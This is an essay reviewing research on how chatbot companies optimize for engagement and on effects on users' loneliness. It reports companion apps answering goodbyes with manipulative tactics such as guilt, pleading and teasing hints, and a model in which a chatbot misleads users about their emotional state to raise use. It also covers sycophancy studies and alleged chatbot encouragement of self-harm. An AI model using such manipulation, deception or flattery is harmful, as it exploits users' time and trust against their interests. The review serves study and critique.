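A chatbot's reply to a goodbye is a good place to look for the influence of engagement. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. The researchers collected 200 replies from each app and judged which ones were emotionally manipulative.

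The share was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, had none. The paper's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish. Including it lowers the average to 31%.

Many conversations end without a goodbye, which limits the reach of these tactics. In records from Flourish, from an older chatbot called Cleverbot and from an earlier experiment, users said goodbye in 11.5% to 23% of conversations. If goodbyes were as common on the five apps with manipulative replies, roughly 4% to 9% of their conversations would contain such a reply. Goodbyes were more common in longer conversations, so the most engaged users would probably see these replies most often.

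The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and got a randomly chosen type of reply. They could then leave or keep chatting. In another, 1,137 adults read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

| Companion's reply to a goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average further chat | Intention to quit the app (0 to 100) |
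|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary goodbye, for comparison | | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving so soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Pleads that it needs the user | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |

Another 3% of the manipulative replies ignored the goodbye, a tactic the researchers did not test. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

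All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The average number of messages rose from 0.23 after an ordinary goodbye to 3.6 after the hint, which fits the paper's claim of up to 14 times more engagement. The hint also gained the company 82 seconds of users' time.

People who got the hint stayed because they were curious, and the other tactics mostly drew polite or irritated replies. People did not stay because they were having fun. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that about three quarters of the participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, the hint made people more curious but did not change how much they expected to enjoy themselves. This is direct evidence that a chatbot can raise engagement without giving users more of what they want.

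The cruder tactics, pleading and holding the user back, made people much more likely to say they would quit, so a company that cares about retention has a reason to remove them. But the hint kept people longest without increasing their intention to quit, so competition will do little to discourage tactics like it. Participants did rate it as more manipulative than an ordinary goodbye, which suggests that they noticed the trick but didn't mind it enough to leave.

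These results are about the length of a single session. De Freitas and colleagues did not measure whether anyone came back the next day, and what people say about quitting a fictional app may not match what they would do with a real one.

The results also give only limited support to De Freitas's argument about caregiving. Pleading was the least effective tactic, and guilt did not explain why people stayed. De Freitas predicts that such appeals will work better on people who are already attached to their companion. That is plausible, since people are unlikely to become attached in 15 minutes, but it still needs testing.

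The audit also does not show where the manipulative replies came from. A company may have trained or instructed its chatbot to write them, or the chatbot may have learned them from fiction, where dramatic partings are common. Chai, for example, trained its 2023 chatbot on novels. Users also write many of Character.AI's characters. Chai published the most detailed account of optimizing for engagement, yet it had the lowest share of manipulative replies among the five apps that had any. Its system may have changed by 2025, but the result suggests that a chatbot's goodbyes are not a reliable guide to its company's methods. Flourish shows that a companion app can avoid such messages altogether.

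### Kentucky's allegations against Character.AI

Lawsuits can uncover internal documents that could settle questions like these. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, with many of the specific allegations in its complaint blacked out. The state's Attorney General alleged in the complaint that the product offers a "faux interpersonal interaction" that exploits children's inability to tell real friends from artificial ones. The state filed an unredacted version in October.

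Horwitz (2026) reported on the new filing for Reuters in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. The state alleges that the company designed its products in a way that "prioritizes engagement over child wellbeing". The newly disclosed passages Horwitz describes are mostly chat transcripts. In one, a chatbot allegedly called a user "a whale" and suggested starving for a week or two. In another, a chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm. Horwitz notes that the circumstances of the chats are unclear. Character.AI has said it prioritizes its users' safety.

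If the transcripts are genuine, they are alarming, but they are poor evidence of engagement optimization. Insulting users seems unlikely to keep them, and weak safeguards would explain these replies at least as well. The passages that Horwitz describes include no retention targets, A/B test results or staff messages about sacrificing safety to increase use, so the claim about the company's priorities remains an allegation for now.

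### What companies say they optimize

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company's goal is not to hold people's attention. Instead of judging success by time spent or clicks, OpenAI says it cares more about whether users leave having done what they came for, though it also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly.

A company can reject time spent as a goal and still pursue retention. A subscription business can give up time spent more easily than retention. OpenAI kept retention, the measure that had favored HH, and two months later set a target for daily users in the Code Orange memo.

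Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes how the company wants its model to behave and includes an instruction not to encourage engagement or reliance that isn't in the user's interest. This addresses retention more directly than OpenAI's statement does, but it covers the model's conduct. A company could give its model that instruction and still choose between versions by counting return visits, as OpenAI did while its own rules forbade sycophancy.

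Outsiders can check some of this by running public tests for sycophancy on released chatbots, and De Freitas and colleagues audited six apps without any company's help. But Williams and colleagues found that tests with standard prompts can miss behavior aimed at a small group of users. Outsiders also can't tell from a chatbot's responses why a company chose to release it.

The reasons lie in the reward weights, the A/B test results and the rules for approving a release. After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy and to block a release over behavior problems in the model, even if the A/B tests looked good. Georgetown Law found in July 2025 that the company had published only general summaries of its fixes, had not arranged for independent verification and had not disclosed the benchmarks it used to decide on releases. The public knows about HH's effect on return visits only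 because employees talked to reporters. The strongest evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise would be a record of versions it decided not to release even though they brought more users back.

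## Why users may chat more than is good for them

Heavy use is a mistake only if users had decided beforehand to chat less, or would decide to if they better understood the effects. But people can also lose out without making a mistake, if a chatbot controls information they need.

### A rational user and a misleading chatbot

*Sweet Little Lies* (Pahuja, Guo and Syed, 2026) models an emotional support chatbot whose developer wants to keep people talking. The user reasons perfectly and knows how often the chatbot misleads. On any given evening, the user is either in a bad emotional state and would benefit from support, or in a good one. The user can't tell which, but knows the chance of a bad state is *p*. The chatbot can detect the user's state and sends one of two messages, "you need support" or "you're fine". The user then decides whether to chat.

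Chatting in a bad state is worth 1 − *x* to the user, and staying away in a good state is worth *x*. Chatting in a good state or staying away in a bad one is worth nothing. The user will therefore chat only if the chance of a bad state is at least *x*. The company gains 1 if the user chats in either state.

Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *x* is 0.6. Without any message, the user never chats, because a 30% chance of needing support falls short of the 60% threshold. The company would like its chatbot to say "you need support" every evening, but the user would then learn nothing from the message and ignore it. The company does best if the chatbot sends that message on every bad evening and on a fraction *q* of the good ones:

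*q* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *x*)/*x* = (0.3/0.7) × (0.4/0.6) = 2/7

Out of 100 evenings, the user hears "you need support" on all 30 bad ones and on 20 of the 70 good ones. The message is true on 60% of those 50 evenings, which is just enough for the user to act on it. The user therefore chats on half of all evenings instead of none.

The user's average payoff stays the same. Without messages, the user stays away every evening, which is the right choice on 70 of 100 evenings, so the average payoff is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. With the misleading chatbot, the user chats on the 30 bad evenings and stays away on 50 good ones, so the average payoff is again 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.42. Pahuja and colleagues conclude that deception can raise engagement without making the user worse off.

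The conclusion holds only in comparison with a chatbot that gives no information. If the chatbot always told the truth, a user who heard "you need support" could be certain it was so and would chat. The user would therefore chat on the 30 bad evenings and stay away on all 70 good ones, for a payoff of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.54. Pahuja and colleagues miss this because they treat a truthful chatbot like a silent one and assume that the user would never chat with either.

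| Chatbot's messages | Share of evenings spent chatting | User's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.42 |
| Always true | 0.3 | 0.54 |
| Sometimes false, to a user who knows how often | 0.5 | 0.42 |
| Always "you need support", to a user who believes it | 1 | 0.12 |

Deception leaves the user worse off than the truth would by *p*(1 − *x*), or 0.12 here. This loss equals the whole value of the chatbot's information, which the company turns into engagement. Chatting does the user good on only 30 of the 50 evenings they chat, but a usage log would show 50 satisfied visits.

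The user knows the odds and makes the best choice available, so this loss is not an internality. A competitor with a truthful chatbot could win the user over only if it could prove that the chatbot was truthful. That would be hard, since the user can't check the messages against their own state.

The last row of the table goes beyond the paper by dropping the assumption that the user knows how often the chatbot misleads them. A user who believes every message will chat every evening and end up far worse off than with no chatbot. Skepticism protects the rational user, so how much chatbots harm real people depends largely on how well those people judge chatbots and themselves.

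### Habits and self-control

The best evidence on how people misjudge their own use comes from research on social media. In 2020, Allcott and colleagues recruited about 2,000 American adults and had them install an app that recorded how long they used their phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day.

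To test for habit formation, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their app use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less made people want them less, so after the payments ended, the group still used them 19 minutes a day less than the other participants for the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that.

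The researchers had announced the payments three weeks ahead. Anyone who took their habit into account would have started cutting back early, to make the paid weeks easier. Participants cut back early only about 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who pay full attention to their habits. Yet they understood the habit, because when the researchers asked them to forecast their future use, they correctly expected the effect of the payments to last.

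To test for self-control problems, the researchers gave another randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on each app. Changes took effect the next day, so people had to choose their limits before they were tempted to exceed them. Although they weren't paid to set limits, 78% set limits tight enough to matter and kept them into the final weeks. The tool reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep it for three weeks. People with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for a tool that only restricts them.

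Participants also underestimated how much they would use the apps. Those with neither the payments nor the tool exceeded their own predictions by about 6 minutes a day, even though the researchers had just reminded them of their recent use.

The estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use combines these results in two steps. The first step expresses temptation in dollars. A payment of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, and the limits cut it by about 24 minutes in the first three weeks. If use falls in proportion to the payment, about $1.09 an hour would have the same effect as the limits. An hour on the apps therefore seemed worth about $1.09 more in the moment than it had in advance. This figure is a measured version of one part of the $3 internality invented for the worked example.

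The second step adds the effect of habit. In the fitted model, a lasting increase of one minute a day leads to about half a minute of further use. That half minute leads to another quarter of a minute, and so on, until the total is about two minutes. The 24 minutes therefore become about 48, which is 31% of 153.

The direct reduction of 16% is better supported than the doubling. If the doubling were right, the limits should have worked better over time as habits faded, but their effect shrank slightly, perhaps because people lost some of their motivation or because habits respond differently to limits than to payments. However, most of the alternative assumptions that Allcott and colleagues tried gave an estimate above 31%.

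People can overuse social media this much and still be better off with it than without it. In a 2026 policy brief, Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year for all American users. They cite estimates that a single platform gives Americans $50 billion to more than $300 billion of value a year. The loss is also very uneven. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants, but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

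### Why the estimate doesn't apply to chatbots

The 31% figure comes from volunteers using particular apps at the start of the pandemic. Allcott and colleagues warn that it may not apply even to today's social media, where short videos have become much more common.

Chatbots differ from those apps in ways that could make the figure higher or lower. A social media feed supplies the next post without any effort from the user, while most chatbots wait for the user to write something. Someone who asks an assistant to fix a spreadsheet usually stops when the spreadsheet works. A conversation with a companion chatbot has no such stopping point, and some companions discourage people from leaving.

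Evidence on chatbot habits is limited and mixed. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), only 22% of participants kept using the chatbot after the study, while 62% of a comparison group kept playing word games. But some people report being addicted. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), which draws on online forum posts, distinguishes addiction to escapist roleplay, to companions and to an endless pursuit of information. It also warns against treating everyday behavior as a disorder, and cites research in which people who used chatbots mainly to find information reported greater well-being. Because these uses differ so much, an average across them would describe few users.

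Time spent may also be the wrong measure of overuse. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, those who considered themselves dependent on chatbots used them more often than others did, but their sessions were not significantly longer. Someone who checks every small decision with a chatbot may spend only a few minutes a day on it and still rely on it more than they would like.

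### An experiment that would measure chatbot overuse

Researchers could get a figure for chatbots by repeating the social media experiment with some changes. They would again pay some participants to cut back, announce the payments in advance, offer others a tool for setting limits, and ask everyone to predict their future use. They would also need to recruit companion users and assistant users separately, count visits as well as minutes, and track use on computers as well as phones. Allcott and colleagues could not track use on computers.

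Participants should be able to set separate limits for work and for companionship. Otherwise, someone who wants fewer late-night conversations would have to give up help with their job. The researchers would also have to record what people did instead of chatting, since replacing a chatbot with a video feed may not make them better off. In the social media experiment, about half of the time that the limits freed up went to other phone apps.

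The most useful addition would be to vary the chatbot, giving half the participants an ordinary version and half a version that the developer had selected for retention. Suppose the retention version adds 15 minutes of use a day. If the limits cut use by 5 minutes on the ordinary version and by 12 minutes on the retention version, about 7 of the 15 extra minutes are overuse. If the limits cut 5 minutes from both, the extra 15 minutes are time people would have planned to spend.

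This comparison would apply Allcott and colleagues' distinction between addictive and merely engaging features. Both keep people on an app longer, but people choosing in advance would prefer an app without the addictive ones. A/B tests of return visits and surveys of heavy users cannot distinguish the two.

Limits reveal only the problems that people know they have. A user who doesn't know that late conversations are harming their sleep won't set a limit, and the experiment would wrongly count their use as well chosen. To detect such unrecognized harms, the researchers could ask participants to predict how they would sleep and feel after a month with each version, then compare those predictions with how the people who used it slept and felt.

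Chatbot companies could do most of this cheaply, because they already randomly assign users to different versions of their chatbots. Outside researchers would need the companies' data or several thousand volunteers.

### How flattering advice affects decisions

A chatbot's flattery can mislead people about its value by making bad advice feel good. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether such flattery leads people to make worse choices. They recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The decisions included estimating a tax bill, dividing money with a stranger, choosing between savings and shares, and judging a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Most of the decisions affected participants' pay.

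Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then decided alone. On others they talked for a few minutes before deciding, either to an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 or to a version that the researchers had instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning.

Even the ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version. The researchers surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted polarization, meaning that the choices of people who lean in opposite directions would end up further apart.

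The ordinary chatbot instead brought the two sides closer together. Among participants who decided alone, the two sides' average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. (A standard deviation measures how widely choices vary.) Talking to the chatbot narrowed that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in ten of the 30 tasks. Only one task, in which people said how much they would pay for two bags of coffee, showed a comparable widening.

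The more sycophantic version had almost no effect on the gap. So flattery pushes people toward their existing views, but at ordinary levels the information in the chatbot's advice outweighs this effect. Only six of the 249 experts predicted this combination of results. On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations.

Conlon and Schwardmann then asked whether the market was likely to make matters worse. They sent the participants' standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but about two thirds were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary chatbot. Sycophancy showed no significant upward trend after 2024.

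Participants didn't want more flattery either. They rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment, on scales from 1 to 5. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot again, though that difference could be due to chance. These effects are tiny. People seemed to care more about having a better model, since using GPT-5.2 instead of the older GPT-4o raised the share who wanted the same chatbot again by more than 5 percentage points.

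There was also no sign that chatbots misled their keenest users the most. Participants asked for a chatbot's help more often on tasks where they later found it useful, and the gap narrowed more among people who used AI at least weekly.

This is strong evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy makes people's everyday decisions more extreme. It is much weaker evidence about overuse, because the researchers set each conversation's length, at between two and a half and four minutes. They also note that flattery could do more damage where people's identity or ego is at stake. Less reassuringly, the more sycophantic version made participants more certain of their choices than the ordinary one, yet seemed to improve their accuracy less. Someone who relies on their own sense of certainty would therefore overrate its advice.

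### Why studies of flattery disagree

Other researchers have found that people prefer flattering chatbots. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version rated the quality of its answers 9% higher than those who got a non-sycophantic version did. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

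In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabeled chatbots. One agreed with them, one stayed neutral and one challenged them. Afterward, 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the one that agreed with them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compared different levels of flattery. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so they compared a normal level of flattery with an unusually low one. Ibrahim and colleagues deliberately removed validating language from their neutral chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal level with a higher one.

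In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) made four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, one was told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and two were told to be sycophantic to different degrees. Naveed and Fain ran standard tests on each version, then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of them.

| Version | Accepted the user's assumptions | Still correct after repeated pushback | Satisfaction compared with the objective version (5-point scale) | Average exchanges per discussion |
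|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 20% | 82% | | 3.6 |
| Ordinary | 50% | 60% | +0.64 | 3.4 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 59% | 45% | +0.47 | 3.4 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 72% | 9% | +0.52 | 3.3 |

People were clearly less satisfied with the objective version than with the ordinary one, but adding more flattery did not raise satisfaction further. The number of exchanges hardly changed, so higher satisfaction did not mean longer conversations. Naveed and Fain did not separate agreement from warmth, so some participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its honesty.

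If approval levels off like this, companies that compete for it have little reason to keep adding flattery, which fits the lack of a trend across the 54 models. But they also have little reason to reduce it below the level users like best, even if a less flattering chatbot would be more accurate.

What users want from a chatbot also depends on the task. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, money was at stake in most decisions, and a chatbot that only agreed with people wasn't much help. People who talk about a painful conflict may want something else. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, those who chose the sycophantic chatbot tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

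People's preferences also change over time. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. Such warmth appeals to people in a similar way to flattery, though the two are not the same. Moderately warm versions were the most popular. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points.

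People's attachment grew over the same period. Each week the researchers asked participants how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness rose in every group, slightly faster among those with the warm versions. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern psychologists see in addiction, where people keep wanting something they like less and less. The comparison is suggestive, but the growth rates differed by less than a point a week, and most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the chatbot.

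The trial's lesson for training is that ratings from a first conversation exaggerate how much people will like a warm chatbot later. The appeal of being agreed with may wear off more slowly. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 people. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot kept rating it more helpful than others rated the neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it.

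Users who want flattery aren't necessarily making a mistake. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from a forum about ChatGPT. Many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating, and some wrote instructions to stop it. But others who were isolated or dealing with trauma deliberately sought affirmation. About 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, based on a keyword count that doesn't measure how many users are addicted.

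People who knowingly choose comfort over criticism are getting what they want, and many of those who picked the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' study seem to have done so. The same can't be said of people who take agreement as evidence that they are right. In another experiment by Cheng and colleagues, participants imagined being the person whom most outside readers had blamed in a dispute. Those who read a flattering answer became more convinced that they were in the right and rated that answer as the better one.

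## What the evidence shows about users' wellbeing

Users can misjudge a chatbot without being harmed, so critics of engagement optimization also need evidence about users' wellbeing. Researchers have run several randomized trials and followed some users for a year. Most of the effects they found on loneliness are small, and they include both increases and decreases.

### Why heavy users could be lonelier

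Lonely people have more reason than others to talk to a chatbot, so a survey that finds heavy users to be lonely doesn't show what made them lonely. Suppose 1,000 adults each rate their loneliness at 4 out of 10 in January. In March, 100 of them go through a breakup that would raise their loneliness to 8, but they all start talking to a companion chatbot, which keeps it to 7. The other 900 never try one and stay at 4. A survey taken then would find the chatbot users lonelier than everyone else, even though the chatbot had made them less lonely than they would have been without it.

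Suppose a chatbot makes its users 1 point less lonely than they would have been without it. A researcher who surveys everyone in June could still find the users 3 points lonelier than other people. Comparing these answers with those from January would make the chatbot seem even more harmful, because the two groups started out equally lonely and only the users got lonelier.

Reverse causation, where loneliness leads to the chatting, can make a chatbot look harmful when it isn't. Selection, where people who choose a product already differ from those who don't, can mislead in the same way. If shy students are more likely to download a companion app and also make fewer friends in their first year, the app's users will end up lonelier than other students even if the app does nothing.

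A randomized trial deals with both problems. If the researcher had flipped a coin to decide which of the 100 people got the chatbot, about half would have ended up at 7 and half at 8, and the difference would have been the chatbot's true effect.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In one of the largest trials, researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that harms the rest of a person's life.

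In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. An earlier version, from March 2025, reported that people who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. But that comparison held daily use constant, even though the assigned mode had changed daily use. People averaged 4.35 minutes a day with text, 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging voice. Someone who typed for six minutes a day was therefore keener to use the chatbot than most of their group, while someone who spent six minutes with the engaging voice was typical. Comparing those two people reintroduces the selection problem that random assignment had removed.

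In the trial's most worrying result, people who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot. But the researchers did not assign how long people chatted, so this is a correlation, and it could have arisen in the same way as the one in the breakup example. They adjusted for people's starting scores, but that can't account for anything that happened during the month. Use was also fairly light, with even the heaviest user averaging 28 minutes a day, less than a third of the 93 minutes that Claypool cites for Character.AI.

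On average, participants' loneliness fell slightly over the four-week trial, and so did the time they spent with other people. Since everyone used ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues could not tell whether it caused either change. They suggest that holidays and the season may have contributed.

Members of the same team also studied ChatGPT use outside a trial. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most sampled users had fairly neutral or practical conversations. A small number produced a disproportionate share of the emotional ones, and very heavy users showed more signs of dependence. That last link is again a correlation, but the findings suggest that averages over hundreds of ordinary users, as in the trial above, could hide a large effect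 on a few.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

The best-supported benefit of companion chatbots is short-term relief from loneliness. De Freitas, Uğuralp and colleagues (2024), in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, found that talking to a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. In another, week-long study, people consistently felt less lonely after using the chatbot, apparently mainly because they felt heard.

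Participants also underestimated how much the chatbot would help, which would lead people to use companions too little. Critics worry about the opposite mistake. However, De Freitas notes in his later review that the relief did not build up across sessions. Relief that has to be renewed every day is still worth having, as with a painkiller, unless it replaces something that would last longer.

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial at the university in which researchers randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only those who texted another student ended up less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

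De Freitas questions this trial because the paired students had met briefly in person beforehand and because it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The students texting a peer were also getting to know a possible friend on their own campus, which no chatbot can offer. That is a fair advantage for human contact, but it makes the result harder to apply to someone who is housebound or has nobody to text. The trial also gives no sign that the chatbot did harm. It would cause a loss only for students who used it when they would otherwise have contacted someone.

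In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks on either the companion chatbot Replika or the New York Times word games. Among the 155 people who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with family and friends. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial was more likely than not to miss an effect smaller than about 0.3 standard deviations. The result therefore makes a large benefit or harm unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

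After one and two weeks, the Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support than the word game group, but the difference had disappeared by the third week. The early difference could mean that the chatbot made people more interested in company, or that it left them wanting more than it could provide.

The follow-up four weeks later is the best evidence that not everyone who tries a companion gets hooked. Of the 65 people in each group who answered, only 6 in the Replika group said they were still chatting with it, while 26 in the other group were still playing word games. This was a hard comparison for Replika, because the games included Wordle, which many people play every day by choice. Participants had also signed up for a paid study, not for a companion, and people who go looking for one may find it much harder to give up.

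A chatbot built to improve wellbeing may do more lasting good. De Freitas cites a six-week study in which college students with a wellness-oriented companion ended up feeling less lonely and more connected to their university than students without it. Because the other students got nothing, some of the improvement may have come from being offered help at all. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that companions in general are harmful.

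### Two weeks without AI

A trial that gives people a chatbot for a few weeks can't show what years of use have done to them. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead took AI away from people who were used to it. They recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and randomly assigned them to go without AI for either 14 days or one day. Software blocked more than thirty AI assistants during that time.

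Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group. That difference would move a person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. The two-week group also saw other people in person more often and felt better supported. They did not work any more or less, and there was no significant effect on their emotional state or broader wellbeing.

These people used ChatGPT mainly as a tool rather than as a friend. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84% of them, and relationships and personal reflection made up only 3% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Some said that when they went without AI, they asked friends, family or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a useful tool can crowd out small everyday encounters even when nobody means it to replace them.

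If that is the reason, the result has little to do with engagement optimization, because a chatbot that never flattered anyone would answer the same questions and replace the same encounters. The effect also did not depend on how much time people had spent with AI each day, although it was larger for people who had had ChatGPT accounts longer. If the problem were too many hours of chatting, the heaviest users should have gained the most from stopping.

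The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew how long they were going without AI, and some may have expected a two-week break to do them good. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded people who relied on it heavily.

Two weeks after the break ended, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations. But only 66% of the one-day group answered that last survey, compared with 76% of the two-week group, so the remaining participants in the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Among those who shared their ChatGPT data, use also did not differ significantly between the groups by then, so it is hard to explain why the effect would have lasted unless people kept habits or friendships they picked up during the break.

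### Following users for a year

Harm could take longer to appear than any of these trials lasted. Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn looked for it by following more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months (*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, 2026). Participants reported their chatbot use and loneliness four times, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*.

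Folk and Dunn found that people who increased their social use of chatbots later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation, but not on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. On the broader measure, the only significant link was that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more.

Repeated surveys are better than a single one because they show which change came first. But a breakup between two surveys could still cause both the chatbot use and the loneliness. Folk and Dunn urge caution because their analysis was exploratory, meaning they did not set out to test a prediction fixed in advance. Their study is better evidence that loneliness leads people to use chatbots than that chatbots make people lonely.

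In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) claim that companion chatbots lower wellbeing by reducing contact with other people. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. People who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower wellbeing. Spending less time with people in person statistically accounted for most of that link.

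The effect of more intense chatbot use on wellbeing through reduced contact with other people is tiny. People whose chatbot use at the second survey was one standard deviation more intense spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others. An extra standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives a loss of about 0.02 standard deviations of wellbeing.

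Even that figure may not reflect an effect of chatbots. People reported their use, contact and wellbeing in the same survey, the second one, so the figure can't show which changed first. Someone who becomes depressed may see their friends less and use chatbots more as a result. The order is clear for chatbot use in the first survey and wellbeing in the second, but the two had no significant direct link. Zhang and colleagues also lost track of 63% of their original participants. They adjusted some of their estimates for this, but nobody knows how the missing users fared.

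Surveys taken at a single point in time help show which users are struggling. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with limited social networks who turn to companions for emotional support. Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, analyzed a survey of 467 people who talk to AI socially. Those with the closest bonds to their chatbot felt the most cared for by it, but closeness was only weakly related to loneliness. A chatbot may meet a need for warmth without changing how isolated a person is, though a single survey can't establish this.

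### Replika users on Reddit

Researchers can also track people through their own writing instead of relying on self-reports. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the Reddit posts of 1,984 Replika users from the year before and the year after they first posted in a Replika forum. The study compared these users with people who had similar posting histories from three other groups: those in forums about ChatGPT and other assistants, those in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and those who had not posted about AI assistants.

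The researchers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as a frightening news event, cancels out. Software estimated the share of each person's posts that contained language typical of loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts, but did not diagnose these conditions. Relative to the three comparison groups, the share of Replika users' posts with lonely language rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points, and the share with suicidal language rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points.

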